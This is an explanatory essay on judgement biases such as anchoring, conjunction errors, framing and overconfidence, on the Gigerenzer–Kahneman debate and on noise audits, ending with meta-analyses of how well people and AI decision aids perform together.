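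Tversky and Kahneman first explained anchoring by proposing that people start from a number they are given and adjust, but stop too soon. This also happens when people supply the starting number themselves. High-school students had five seconds to estimate 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 and gave a median of 2,250. Others saw the same numbers in ascending order and gave a median of 512. Both groups presumably multiplied the first few numbers and guessed upwards from there, but both medians were far below the true product, 40,320. By 1983 Tversky and Kahneman had come to think that anchoring often happens without deliberate adjustment and without people noticing.

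Anchoring has the best replication record of all the errors on the list. Klein and colleagues gave people numbers that were clearly too high or too low before asking them for four estimates, such as the height of Mount Everest and the population of Chicago. All four effects were significant in each of the 36 samples, with *d* between 1.17 and 2.42. The original experiment found an effect of 0.93, but its design differed enough that the figures are not strictly comparable. *Online panels in social science research* (2019) reports that the Everest effect appeared in every online sample but was smaller among people who had failed a screening test.

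People differ in how strongly anchors influence them, but personality does not seem to explain why. Schindler, Querengässer and colleagues (2021), in *Bayes Factors show evidence against systematic relationships between the anchoring effect*, found the usual anchoring effects among 1,000 people in a laboratory and evidence against any link with personality. An organisation therefore can't avoid anchoring by choosing staff with the right temperament. Tiredness may also matter less than expected. *Anchoring and Sleep Inertia* (2022) reports that waking people during the night did not magnify the effect. Anchors influenced seven of the eight tasks, including offers in a negotiation, but not an estimate of the distance from Lisbon to Moscow.

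Most of these experiments made people attend to the number before they answered, so they are weaker evidence about incidental anchors, numbers that merely happen to be in view, such as a patient's room number beside a risk estimate. A designer worried about a stray number on the screen should test whether it changes people's answers.

Anchoring can also distort plans. Suppose a project has 10 independent steps, each with a 95% chance of success. People who start from 95% and adjust too little will overestimate the project's chance of success, which is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. In an experiment by Bar-Hillel, most people preferred betting on drawing a red marble seven times in a row from a bag that was 90% red, a 48% chance, to betting on drawing one red marble from a bag that was half red. People make the opposite error with machines that fail if any part fails. They start from the small risk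 of one part failing and underestimate the total risk.

### Conjunctions, frames and overconfidence

People sometimes judge a specific description to be more probable than a general one that includes it, a mistake psychologists call the conjunction error. In an experiment Kahneman describes, participants read that Linda is 31, single, outspoken and very bright. She studied philosophy, and as a student she cared deeply about discrimination and took part in anti-nuclear demonstrations. Kahneman reports that 89% of participants ranked Linda as more likely to be a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement than to be a bank teller, which can't be right because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. They seem to have answered this way because Linda resembles a feminist bank teller more than a typical bank teller.

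Adding detail to a forecast can make it more convincing but less likely to come true. Professional forecasters rated a California earthquake causing a flood that drowned more than 1,000 people as more likely than a flood that deadly happening anywhere in the United States for any reason. Planners who work from scenarios and investigators who prefer the most complete story are prone to the same error.

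Framing is the effect of wording on a choice when the facts stay the same. In the best-known example, a disease threatens 600 people. One programme would save 200 for certain, and the other has a one-third chance of saving everyone and a two-thirds chance of saving no one. Most people choose the certain option. When that option is described as 400 people dying for certain, most prefer the gamble. Klein and colleagues reproduced the effect at about half its original size, with a *d* of 0.60 against 1.13, and found it significant in 86% of their samples. A surgeon who quotes survival rates to one patient and death rates to another could lead them to different decisions.

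More recent evidence comes from research on mental accounting, the related habit of sorting money into categories and treating each differently. Li and Feldman repeated 17 classic problems with about 500 people each in *Revisiting mental accounting classic paradigms* (2025). They found support for 11 of the original results, mixed support for 3 and no support for 3.

Overconfidence means being surer of a judgement than one's accuracy justifies. Researchers measure it by asking people for a range that they are 98% certain contains the true value of something, such as next month's level of a stock index. Only 2% of the true values should fall outside these ranges, but Tversky and Kahneman reported that about 30% did in most studies, for experts as well as beginners. They attributed this partly to anchoring, in which people start from their best guess and set the limits too close to it.

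The way a researcher asks for an estimate can affect whether people are too confident or not confident enough. For 24 quantities, such as the air distance from New Delhi to Peking, one group named a high value that they thought the true figure had a 10% chance of exceeding, and a low value that they thought it had a 10% chance of falling below. These events happened 24% of the time, so the group was too confident. A second group saw the values and estimated the odds themselves. They gave an average probability of 34% to events that happened 26% of the time, so they weren't confident enough. A company that wants realistic cost estimates from its engineers may therefore do better to ask how likely the project is to exceed a particular budget than to ask for a range.

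### One explanation for several errors

In the 2002 chapter *Representativeness Revisited*, Kahneman and Frederick explained several of these errors by attribute substitution, in which people answer an easier question in place of a hard one without noticing. People judge Linda's job by how well she fits each description instead of how probable it is, and they estimate how often an event occurs by how easily examples come to mind.

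Kahneman's strongest evidence comes from an experiment about a fictional graduate student, Tom W., whom a psychologist had described as orderly, rather dull and fond of science fiction. One group ranked nine fields of study by how closely Tom resembled a typical student in each. Another group, all graduate students in psychology, ranked the fields by how likely Tom was to be studying each. The two rankings were almost identical, with a correlation of 0.98. A third group estimated each field's share of graduate students, and these estimates had a correlation of −0.63 with the probability rankings, so the psychology students tended to think Tom more likely to be in the fields that seemed smaller. They knew that the description came from old tests of doubtful value, which should have made them rely more on the sizes of the fields.

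Kahneman extends the idea to errors that have nothing to do with probability. People thinking about a group tend to picture a typical member, and the picture doesn't change with the size of the group. In one survey, households said they would pay an average of $80 to save 2,000 birds from drowning in oil ponds, $78 to save 20,000 and $88 to save 200,000. They seem to have put a value on the image of one drowning bird. On this account, ignoring the number of birds is the same kind of mistake as ignoring base rates or sample sizes.

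People can also substitute a feeling for a harder judgment. Those who like a technology tend to judge its benefits large and its drawbacks small, especially under time pressure, although in real choices greater benefits usually come with greater drawbacks. Someone reviewing a supplier they like might judge its safety record by that liking.

Attribute substitution doesn't explain anchoring or framing, which are also on the list. Kahneman attributes framing to a different habit, accepting a problem as someone else has worded it. The theory is also easier to apply after the fact, because it doesn't predict which substitute a person will choose. Designers can still use it by looking for an easier question that people might answer instead of the hard one.

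### Expertise and incentives

Training in statistics prevents only some errors. Kahneman and Frederick trace the research programme back to a survey of 84 people at psychology meetings in 1969, several of whom had written statistics textbooks. The respondents put too much trust in the results of small samples, although most of them could easily have calculated the right answers. Tversky and Kahneman found that experts avoid simple mistakes such as the gambler's fallacy but make similar ones when the statistical issue is harder to see.

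People can draw the wrong lesson from experience. Flight instructors told Tversky and Kahneman that trainees usually landed worse after praise for an excellent landing and better after harsh criticism for a rough one. The instructors concluded that criticism works and praise does harm. But an unusually good or bad landing is partly luck, so the next one will tend to be closer to average whatever the instructor says. A hospital may be making the same mistake if it introduces a checklist after an unusually bad month and credits the checklist with the improvement that follows.

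Courts sometimes wrongly disregard base rates too. Bar-Hillel notes that judges were often reluctant to admit base rates as evidence because they considered them irrelevant to the case. She thought some of these objections were sound and others were clear examples of the error.

Practice seems to reduce errors when people get quick, clear feedback. Kahneman describes experiments in which sports-card traders bid on ten cards in excellent condition, or on the same ten plus three in poor condition. Less experienced traders who saw only one set bid an average of $4.05 for the ten cards but $1.82 for all thirteen. Highly experienced traders made the same error to a much smaller degree. The error disappeared when traders saw both sets together, because they could see that one contained the other.

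Many professionals never get feedback on whether their confidence matches their accuracy. Tversky and Kahneman point out that people don't naturally group their predictions by how confident they were, so a doctor who is right only half the time when 90% sure may never find out. To detect the error, someone has to record each prediction with its confidence level and count how many at each level were correct.

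Money and high stakes do little to correct these errors. Kahneman cites a 1999 review by Camerer and Hogarth, which found no support for the idea that high stakes make people rational. Many of Bar-Hillel's participants answered her problems as part of a university entrance exam and presumably tried hard. Incentives can make people think longer, but someone who doesn't realise that the base rate matters will spend the extra time on the witness. Kahneman adds that people with a lot at stake may use the time to defend a decision they have already made.

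### Finding the errors in a particular task

A designer can begin by writing down what the person has to judge and everything that ought to affect the answer. The radiologist has to judge the probability that this patient has the disease, which should depend on the scan, the patient's history and how common the disease is among similar patients. The designer then notes what the radiologist sees and remembers when making the judgement. A factor that ought to matter is a likely source of error if it is missing from the screen or doesn't affect how closely a scan resembles a typical tumour.

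The features of the task then suggest which errors to test for. The usual test is to change one thing and see whether the answers change as they should.

| Feature of the task | Error to look for | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Detailed evidence about one case, and a rare condition | Underweighting the base rate | Change the stated base rate; answers should change |
| Percentages from small numbers of cases | Trusting small samples | Keep the percentage and change the number of cases; confidence should change |
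| Estimates of frequency from memory | Availability | Compare the estimates with records |
| A number in view before the estimate | Anchoring | Change the number at random; answers should stay the same |
| Forecasts in the form of detailed stories | Conjunction error | Remove a detail; the probability should stay the same or rise |
| Outcomes that can sound like gains or losses | Framing | Change the wording; choices should stay the same |
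| Ranges or stated probabilities | Overconfidence | Count how often the true value falls outside the range |

The anchoring test works only if the number is irrelevant. Another doctor's earlier estimate contains information, so a radiologist who moves towards it may be reasoning well. Whether some of the other patterns are errors also depends on how the person understood the question and what they were trying to achieve.

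The designer should randomly assign each person one version. Tversky and Kahneman report that base rates have more influence when each person sees several of them, because the variation draws attention to them. But varying irrelevant information also increases its influence. A radiologist who sees one scan twice with different disease rates will guess what the experiment is about, and may perform better than on an ordinary day.

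The test should also resemble the job. People who make many judgements with the same base rate, especially if they learn the outcomes, use that rate more than people who answer a single puzzle. The taxicab problem may therefore exaggerate the errors of a radiologist who reads 50 scans a day and learns the biopsy results. It may better represent a doctor seeing a rare disease for the first time. The best test would be a normal day's cases, with disease about as rare as it is in the clinic.

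Designers are also prone to these errors, particularly to trusting small samples too much, as Tversky and Kahneman found that researchers do. Suppose an anchor raises the estimates of half of all radiologists and has no effect on the rest. If a designer tested the anchor on only four radiologists, there would be a 1 in 16 chance that none was susceptible, and the designer could wrongly conclude that anchoring does not affect the task.

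## Deciding what counts as an error

Designers need to know the right answer to a problem before they can correct a bias, but psychologists disagree about the right answers even to some of the classic problems. Gerd Gigerenzer (1991), the best-known critic of the classic experiments, argued that most so-called cognitive illusions do not violate probability theory. Other researchers accept that the answers are wrong but doubt that a sensible person with limited time would do better. Each view suggests a different remedy.

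### Gigerenzer's objections

Tversky and Kahneman call it an error to think Linda is more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller, because this breaks the conjunction rule. Gigerenzer (1996), in *On Narrow Norms and Vague Heuristics*, gives two reasons why the rule may not apply.

Some statisticians hold that a probability describes how often something happens in a long series of similar cases, and so doesn't apply to a single event. Linda is one person, who either is a bank teller or isn't, so on their view neither answer about her can break a law of probability.

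The other reason is that people may have understood the words differently. The *Oxford English Dictionary* lists "plausible" as one meaning of "probable", and a feminist bank teller is a more plausible Linda. People who see "bank teller" next to "feminist bank teller" may also take the first to mean a bank teller who isn't a feminist. Gigerenzer cites studies in which about 20 to 50% of participants seem to have read it that way. On that reading neither group contains the other, so the rule doesn't apply.

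Gigerenzer also objects to starting with a statistical rule and adding the story afterwards. In the taxicab problem, Bayes' rule gives 41% only if the witness errs at the same rates in the street as in the court's test. Gigerenzer prefers Michael Birnbaum's analysis, which starts with how a witness might decide what to report, for example by trying to minimise some kind of error. A witness who knows that blue cabs are rare might say "blue" only when very sure. If that witness recognises 60% of blue cabs and calls only 5% of green ones blue, the probability that a cab reported as blue is blue becomes 0.09 / (0.09 + 0.0425), or 68%.

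A designer can check for misunderstandings by asking users to explain in their own words what question they answered. The objection about single events has less force for a hospital than for a company deciding on its only merger. Even someone who refuses to assign a probability to one patient can count how many of the patients rated at 30% had the disease, while the company has no such series of cases.

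### A screening test in natural frequencies

Gigerenzer's most useful claim for designers is that people reason better about the same facts when they see them as counts. Suppose that 1% of the women who attend breast screening have cancer. The test is positive for 80% of women with cancer and for 9.6% of women without it. Bayes' rule gives the probability that a woman with a positive test has cancer:

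(0.01 × 0.80) / (0.01 × 0.80 + 0.99 × 0.096) ≈ 0.078.

Gigerenzer and Hoffrage (1995), in *How to Improve Bayesian Reasoning Without Instruction*, argued that the calculation is simpler with frequencies. *The effects of mental steps and compatibility on Bayesian reasoning* reprints their counts. Of 1,000 women, 10 have cancer, and 8 of those 10 test positive. Of the 990 without cancer, 95 test positive. So 8 of the 103 women who test positive have cancer, which is again about 8%.

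These counts are natural frequencies, which come from sorting one group of people step by step. They already include the base rate, because the 8 and the 95 come from the same 1,000 women. "80 out of 100 women with cancer" and "96 out of 1,000 women without it" are also frequencies, but each starts from a different group, so the reader has to account for the base rate separately.

Doctors benefit as well as students. Gigerenzer and Hoffrage (1999) reported that 8% of physicians came close to the right answer to a similar breast cancer problem when they saw probabilities, and 46% did when they saw frequencies. Other researchers have found smaller gains. In a meta-analysis by McDowell and Jacobs, the success rate was 4% with probabilities and 24% with natural frequencies (cited in Weber, Binder and Krauss, 2018, *Why Can Only 24% Solve Bayesian Reasoning Problems in Natural Frequencies*). Chapman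 and Liu (2009, *Numeracy, frequency, and Bayesian reasoning*) tested 342 college students and found that the benefit went mainly to those good with numbers.

Changing the format is easy and helps, but about three-quarters of people still get the answer wrong. The designer of the radiologist's aid should therefore display the result as well as the counts, for example "of 103 patients with this label, about 8 have the disease". The counts also have to reflect how common the disease is among the clinic's patients. If 100 of every 1,000 patients have the disease, the same test gives 80 true alarms and about 86 false ones, so nearly half of the alarms are correct.

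### When ignoring information is sensible

Many of the classic errors consist of ignoring relevant information. But Gigerenzer and his colleagues have studied simple rules that ignore most of the available information and still do well. One kind is the fast-and-frugal tree, a short list of yes-or-no questions in which at least one answer to each question leads straight to a decision.

In the 1990s, the physicians Lee Green and David Mehr designed a simple decision tree for patients who might be having a heart attack. The doctor first looks for a particular change in the heart tracing, and a patient who has it goes to the coronary care unit. Otherwise, the doctor asks whether chest pain is the main complaint. If it isn't, the patient goes to an ordinary bed. If it is, the doctor checks a short list of other warning signs. A patient with any of them goes to coronary care, and a patient with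 none goes to an ordinary bed.

The tree never weighs one fact against another. A patient whose tracing shows the change goes to coronary care, however reassuring everything else looks. The order of the questions and exits also sets the balance between the two kinds of mistake. If a "yes" to either of the first two questions led to coronary care, the tree would miss fewer heart attacks but admit more healthy people.

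Simple rules can beat complex ones when data are scarce, because a rule fitted to a small sample also fits the sample's random variation. Suppose a decision aid gives false alarms for 10% of healthy patients across a group of hospitals, but for 13% at one clinic. A manager who estimates the clinic's rate from its last 20 healthy patients gets an unbiased estimate with a standard deviation of √(0.13 × 0.87 / 20), or 7.5 percentage points. A manager who ignores the clinic's data and assumes 10% is always off by 3 points. The average squared error is about 57 for the first manager and 9 for the second, so ignoring the clinic's data is better until it covers about 126 healthy patients.

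Kahneman was not persuaded that people think this way. Collins, in *Kahneman's optimistic view of the mind*, notes that Kahneman mentions Gigerenzer only in the notes and index of *Thinking, Fast and Slow*, and that in the one substantial note he defends the power of the human mind. Designers don't need to settle this, since a doctor can follow a tree printed on a card whether or not doctors naturally think in trees.

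### Kahneman and Tversky's reply

Kahneman and Tversky (1996), in *On the Reality of Cognitive Illusions*, answered that Gigerenzer had attacked a position they didn't hold. By their count, only 2 of the 12 biases in their 1974 article involve the probability of a single event, while Gigerenzer counted 5 of 13. The number of African countries in the United Nations is a matter of fact, so estimates that shift with the spin of a wheel of fortune are wrong whatever probability means. They also thought it unreasonable to exempt judgments about single events from all standards. Most people would agree that a particular patient is less likely to die within a week than within a year, and would call the opposite judgment a mistake.

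Gigerenzer replied that context can change even that. If the patient is already close to death, a sensible listener may take the question to be whether death will come next week or later in the year, and answer "next week". This supports his point about wording, but it doesn't make the rule wrong for someone who understood the question as Kahneman and Tversky meant it.

Kahneman and Tversky had themselves found the effect of frequencies in 1983. They described a health survey of 100 men and asked people how many of the men had had a heart attack, and how many were over 55 and had had one. Only 25% of people gave the second group a higher number, compared with 65% of those who estimated percentages. They suggested that counts help people see that one group lies inside the other. If so, counts should help much less when a person sees only one of the two questions.

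In one test, students estimated how many of 1,000 imaginary women like Linda were bank tellers, feminist bank tellers, or both in turn. Of the students who made both estimates, 64% followed the conjunction rule. But when separate groups made the two estimates, the median answer was "13–20" for bank tellers and "more than 50" for feminist bank tellers.

Gigerenzer objected that no participant in the separate groups had contradicted themselves. Kahneman and Tversky compared this objection to rejecting a drug trial because no patient took both drugs. The comparison between groups matters more to a designer, because a doctor at work usually sees only one version of a question and can't notice the inconsistency by comparing it with another.

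Gigerenzer's deeper complaint was that the heuristics are too vague to test. Representativeness can explain why people give base rates too little weight, and anchoring can explain why they give them too much, so one or the other will fit almost any result. He wanted models that predict when people will go wrong. Kahneman and Tversky answered that much good psychology would fail this test, including the rules for how people see dots as groups. They have a point that their account predicted the result with separate groups of participants in advance. But designers can't use it to predict how large an error will be, so they still have to measure it.

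### A joint experiment

Ralph Hertwig, one of Gigerenzer's collaborators, suspected that the word "and" had misled people. "We invited friends and colleagues" means everyone in either group, so "bank tellers and active feminists" might mean everyone who is either a bank teller or an active feminist. In his study, about 30% of participants who judged that phrase asked which meaning was intended. Estimates averaged 337 women in 1,000 for "bank tellers and active feminists" but 125 for "bank tellers who are active in the feminist movement", close to the 132 for bank tellers alone.

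Kahneman and Hertwig then designed experiments together, with the psychologist Barbara Mellers as referee. *Do Frequency Representations Eliminate Conjunction Effects?* (Mellers, Hertwig and Kahneman, 2001) reports the results. Each participant estimated how many of 100 people like Linda fitted one of several descriptions, sometimes along with unrelated ones such as "high school teachers". Hertwig expected the wording "and are" to remove the error, and Kahneman expected that it wouldn't.

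Twenty years later, Chandrashekar, Cheng and colleagues (2021), in *Frequency estimation and semantic ambiguity do not eliminate conjunction bias*, repeated the test with 1,032 people and no unrelated descriptions.

| Average estimate, out of 100 women like Linda | Bank tellers | Bank tellers "and" feminists | Bank tellers "and are" feminists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1, with one unrelated description | 24.6 | 39.9 | 40.2 |
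| Experiment 2, with none | 21.4 | 30.4 | 21.8 |
| Experiment 3, with five to rank first | 14.3 | 26.4 | 22.8 |
| 2021 replication, with none | 9.9 | 18.8 | 19.6 |

The wording "and are" produced the error in Experiments 1 and 3, as Kahneman had predicted, but not in Experiment 2, where the results fitted Hertwig's prediction. Kahneman suggested that people reason more carefully about a description on its own, which would explain the result of Experiment 2. The replication used the same arrangement as Experiment 2 with far more people and found the error with both wordings, so ambiguity seems a poor explanation for the error in the Linda problem.

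But the error did not appear with every character. James, a rebellious man from a Bohemian family, seems more likely to be an artist than a Republican, yet in the replication people's estimates for Republican artists were no higher than for Republicans. A designer can't assume that a famous bias will appear in a new task, even a very similar one.

Where a bias does appear, Kahneman and Tversky's work suggests correcting it by taking an outside view, which treats a case as one of a class with known outcomes, rather than an inside view, which treats it as unique. In a study by Ruth May, students were 81% confident on average in their individual answers about psychology and got 72% right. They estimated that they had got only 63% right overall, so asking for a total turned overconfidence into underconfidence. Only a record of their answers could give the true figure. A hospital that knows its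 surgeons are right 75% of the time when they claim to be 99% sure could show patients the 75% figure.

### When to trust an expert's intuition

Expert intuition is sometimes more accurate than any rule a designer could write. Gary Klein studied fire commanders and found that they rarely compared options. They recognised a situation, thought of one plan, imagined carrying it out, and changed or dropped it only if it seemed likely to fail. Researchers in the same tradition studied nurses who could detect dangerous infections in newborns before blood tests did, partly from signs that were not yet in the medical literature.

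In 2009 Klein, who admired experts, and Kahneman, who distrusted them, published *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, an attempt to find out where they differed. They agree that intuition is recognition, in which a cue brings back something a person has learned. Intuition therefore deserves trust only when the environment is regular enough to contain reliable cues and the person has had the chance to learn them through long practice with quick, clear feedback.

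There are probably early signs that a burning building will collapse, which an experienced commander can learn, but probably no public signs that a share will rise, because traders would already have acted on them. People can also learn the wrong lesson from regular feedback. Kahneman and Klein cite an early 20th-century doctor who accurately predicted which patients would develop typhoid because he was infecting them. He checked his hunches by feeling patients' tongues and didn't wash his hands in between.

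Confidence is a poor test of whether the conditions hold, because people often feel surest when the evidence is consistent, even if it is weak. A person's profession is not enough to go on either. In a review by James Shanteau, astronomers and livestock judges performed well, while stockbrokers and clinical psychologists performed badly. Nurses, physicians and auditors appeared on both lists. An auditor may be good at checking unpaid bills and poor at detecting fraud, so a designer should judge each task separately.

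The radiologist's task meets the first condition, because tumours leave visible signs, but it may not meet the second. A patient usually has a biopsy only if the radiologist flags the scan, so the radiologist learns about false alarms within days, while a missed tumour may be found years later at another hospital. The remedy here is better feedback, and the hospital could send every later diagnosis to the radiologist who read the scan.

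Feedback can't make people skilled at predicting an outcome when the cues are weak. Kahneman and Klein describe Julie, a student about to graduate who could read fluently at four, and ask readers to guess her average grade. People tend to name a grade as impressive as her early reading. The best guess is much closer to the average, because early reading only weakly predicts later grades. If Julie's reading was 2 standard deviations above average and the correlation were 0.3, the best linear prediction of her grade would be 0.3 × 2 = 0.6 standard deviations above average. A computer can make this correction in every case, but an admissions officer who waits years for each result would have trouble learning it.

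### Bias as an economy of effort

The cognitive scientists Falk Lieder and Thomas Griffiths propose a different standard, called resource rationality, under which some biases are worth having. It judges a way of thinking by whether it makes the best use of a person's limited time and mental capacity, rather than by whether it gives the answer an ideal reasoner would reach.

Their main example is anchoring. They keep Tversky and Kahneman's early idea that people adjust from an anchor and stop short of the right answer, but argue that stopping early can be sensible. Each adjustment takes effort and later ones improve the answer less, so at some point another adjustment isn't worth the effort.

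A simplified version with invented numbers shows how this works. Suppose an estimate starts 40 points from the best answer, each adjustment removes a fifth of the remaining gap, and an adjustment is worth the effort only if it removes at least 2 points. The first adjustment removes 8 points, the seventh removes 2.1, and the eighth would remove only 1.7, so the person should stop after seven, still 8.4 points short. If errors mattered twice as much, removing 1 point would justify an adjustment, and the person should make ten and stop 4.3 points short.

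The theory therefore predicts that higher stakes will reduce anchoring, yet paying people for accuracy did not weaken the effect of Tversky and Kahneman's wheel. A defender could answer that extra effort doesn't help people who don't know whether the anchor is too high or too low. A harder problem is that anchoring may not always involve adjustment. Kahneman and Klein explain it by memory. Asking whether the average German car costs more than $100,000 makes people think of Mercedes, while asking about $30,000 makes them think of Volkswagen. In that case the error comes from which cars come to mind, and adjusting for longer would not remove it.

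A designer can test which explanation fits by giving some users more time. If their estimates move away from the anchor, the remedy is to make checking easier, for example by doing the arithmetic for them. If the estimates don't move, the screen could show a representative sample of past cases to replace the skewed one in memory. Under resource rationality, the time a remedy takes also counts, so removing a small error is not worth an extra screen that takes a minute of every appointment.

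### Training people out of biases

Kahneman and Tversky cite a study in which people gave base rates more weight after researchers encouraged them to think like statisticians, but still less weight than Bayes' rule requires.

Mark Gluck and Gordon Bower had people diagnose 250 imaginary patients and told them after each guess whether the patient had the common disease (75% of cases) or the rare one. The participants then estimated how often patients with each symptom had the rare disease. According to Kahneman and Tversky, they answered as if the two diseases were equally common. Gigerenzer pointed out that Gluck and Bower described the base rate as underused, not ignored, and that a researcher who later repeated the study found no conclusive evidence that people neglected it. Whichever account is right, feedback on each case may teach people to diagnose without teaching them to state accurate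 probabilities, so a designer who needs probabilities should train and test people on estimating them.

Training can work well when it teaches the cues for one particular task. Researchers interviewed the neonatal nurses about what they had noticed in specific cases, confirmed the signs with nurses at another hospital and turned them into a course for newcomers. Kahneman and Klein report that the course spread widely in the profession, though that doesn't show how many infections it caught.

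Researchers know less about whether general lessons transfer to new situations. Carey Morewedge and colleagues reported in 2015 that a single session with a training video or an interactive game reduced several biases, and that much of the gain remained at least two months later. Their tests resembled the training, however, and people knew that they were in a study. In 2019 Anne-Laure Sellier, Irene Scopelliti and Morewedge gave 290 graduate students on professional courses a business case modelled on the decision to launch the space shuttle *Challenger*. The students did not know that the case measured bias. Those who had played the game before solving it were less likely to choose the inferior option that fitted their first hypothesis.

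That is encouraging evidence of transfer, but it concerns one bias and one written case, and the students' decisions had no real consequences. The result also contrasts with practice in the Stroop task, where learning to ignore some digits did not help people ignore others.

A fixed procedure avoids the problem of transfer. In Klein's premortem, members of a team imagine that their plan has failed disastrously, spend two minutes writing down the reasons and then read them out, starting with the leader. Klein and Kahneman both recommend it because it draws on what the experts know and makes it easier to voice doubts. If a hospital schedules a premortem before every major purchase, its managers don't have to remember a lesson about overconfidence when they feel most certain.

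## Choosing between the person, a rule and the two together

A designer who can't train people out of a bias may want a machine to correct people's judgement or replace it. To decide, the designer needs to know how accurate the machine is alone, how accurate people are alone, and how accurate people are when they can see the machine's answer. People who see the answer often do worse than the machine would have done alone.

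### Measuring people's unaided judgement

Suppose an insurer asks its claims adjusters to estimate the cost of repairing a damaged building. On average, their estimates miss the true cost by an amount *B*, the bias. A single estimate misses it by *B* + *e*, where *e* is that estimate's distance from the average estimate. The square of this error is *B*² + 2*Be* + *e*². Averaging over all the adjusters removes the middle term, because the distances above and below the average cancel out. This leaves

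mean squared error = bias² + noise²,

where noise is the standard deviation of the estimates.

If an insurer's adjusters overestimate claims by $10,000 on average, and their estimates have a standard deviation of $20,000, the mean squared error is 10² + 20² = 500, with amounts in thousands of dollars. Removing the bias would reduce it to 400, while halving the noise would reduce it to 10² + 10² = 200. An insurer that corrected only the overestimation would therefore leave the larger source of error in place.

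Averaging four independent estimates would halve the noise but take four times the labour. A fixed rule has no noise, because it always gives the same answer to the same facts. Even a crude rule that missed the cost of every claim by $15,000 would have a squared error of 225, less than half that of the adjusters. Squared error doesn't suit every task, because it treats overestimates and underestimates of the same size as equally bad, while a hospital usually minds a missed tumour much more than a false alarm.

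A noise audit measures noise by having several professionals judge the same cases separately. Kahneman and colleagues describe an accidental audit at a financial services firm, where a longtime customer mistakenly sent the same application to two offices. The offices were supposed to follow the same guidelines but returned very different quotes, and the customer went to a competitor.

Managers seem to expect much less noise than they have. strategy+business' *How noisy is your company* reports that 828 senior executives, asked how much expert judgements would vary, gave a median answer of 10%. Becker's Hospital Review's *The ironically quiet threat plaguing organizations* reports that an audit of one insurance company found a median difference of 55% between underwriters pricing identical policies and 43% between adjusters settling identical claims. If the percentage is relative to the average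 of the two prices, a 55% difference is the gap between $7,250 and $12,750. The trade publication CLM gives a figure of up to 40% for an audit of a large insurer by Kahneman's group, so the exact size is uncertain, but all these figures are several times what the executives expected.

A hospital could audit its radiologists by giving them all the same set of old scans, without the AI labels. Showing each radiologist some of the scans again a few weeks later would reveal how often they contradict their own earlier readings. The hospital can check their answers against later diagnoses, where it has them, to get the baseline that any rule or AI system has to beat.

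### A person against a statistical rule

In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl published *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*, which compared the predictions that clinicians and formulas make from information about a person. In nearly all of the roughly 20 studies he found, the formula did as well as the clinicians or better.

William Grove and colleagues updated the comparison in 2000 with a meta-analysis of 136 studies of human health and behaviour. Formulas and other mechanical rules were about 10% more accurate than clinicians on average. The rules were substantially better in 33 to 47% of the studies and the clinicians in 6 to 16%, depending on the analysis. In the rest, they were about equally accurate.

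Noise is probably part of the explanation. A clinician may weigh the same symptom differently from one day to the next, while a formula gives it the same weight every time. A formula fitted to past cases also weights the base rate properly, which people often fail to do.

The finding has limits. Clinicians and formulas often tied, so in many tasks the argument for a rule is that it is cheaper or more consistent, not more accurate. The studies also compared ways of combining information, which is only part of a clinician's job. Someone still had to notice that a patient was confused or in pain before a formula could use the fact. An AI system that reads scans extracts some of this information itself, so it can replace more of the work than the formulas Meehl studied could. Any rule also depends on past cases with known outcomes that resemble the cases it will be used on.

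Meehl himself described a case in which a person should overrule a formula. The formula may correctly predict that a man goes to the cinema every week, but anyone who knows he has just broken his leg should ignore it. However, people can find a "broken leg" in almost any case, and their exceptions improve on the rule only if they are right more often than wrong.

### What happened when people worked with AI

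If people know things that a machine doesn't, a person and a machine together might do better than either alone. Researchers call this complementarity, or synergy. It is a stricter test than whether AI helps people, because a person who copies a more accurate machine will improve without the pair doing better than the machine alone.

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, applied this test to experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Their search returned 5,126 papers, and they kept the 74 that reported the performance of people alone, the AI alone and the two together. These papers contained 106 experiments and 370 effects. The researchers measured each effect with Hedges' *g*, which corrects the *d* used in the Many Labs projects for small samples.

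People working with AI did better than people alone (average *g* = 0.64), but worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better (*g* = −0.23, 95% CI −0.39 to −0.07). On average, leaving the whole task to the stronger of the two would have given better results.

The results differed by kind of task, and the difference was statistically significant. When people chose among fixed options, as in diagnosis, the pair did worse than the better of the two alone (*g* = −0.27). When they created something, such as a text or an image, the pair seemed to do better (*g* = 0.19), but there were only 34 effects of this kind, too few to rule out a gain of zero.

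Whether the people or the AI did better alone mattered even more. Pairs did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (*g* = −0.54), and better than the people alone when the people were better (*g* = 0.46). One example is an experiment that used the same screen and pool of participants for different tasks.

| Accuracy | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
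| Identifying birds in photographs | 81% | 73% | 90% |

In over 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. Vaccaro and her colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. This is plausible, but they did not test it.

The average of −0.23 predicts little about any particular system, because nearly all the differences among the results (97.7%) reflected real differences among the experiments instead of chance. The comparison is also slightly unfair to the pairs. Each experiment compared them with whichever party had scored higher, and picking the higher of two uncertain scores tends to overstate how well that party performs. The result held when any single experiment or paper was removed. But *Confirmation bias* (2025), a paper on how people supervise AI, points out that the pairs were neither better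 nor worse overall in the experiments from 2022 and 2023.

Nature Human Behaviour's *Peer Review Information* reproduces a referee's deeper objection to an early draft. The referee argued that hospitals keep people involved mainly to catch rare, severe errors, and that average performance doesn't measure how well they do this. Suppose that an AI reads 100 scans and makes 10 errors, 4 missed tumours and 6 false alarms. A radiologist using the AI makes 12 errors, but only 1 is a missed tumour. If a missed tumour does ten times the harm of a false alarm, the AI alone scores 4 × 10 + 6 = 46 for harm and the pair scores 10 + 11 = 21, so the pair is less accurate but does less than half the harm. The published paper accepts the point and recommends measures that account for how serious each kind of error is.

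Most of the systems in those experiments were older than today's chatbots. In October 2026 the same team published a synthesis limited to generative AI (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026, in *AutoAnalysis*). It covers 1,955 effects from 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier analysis. People with generative AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53), but worse than whichever of the two, person or AI, did better alone (*g* = −0.35, with an interval from −0.52 to −0.18). This interval overlaps the earlier one, so the loss may be no larger than before, but newer AI does not seem to have removed it.

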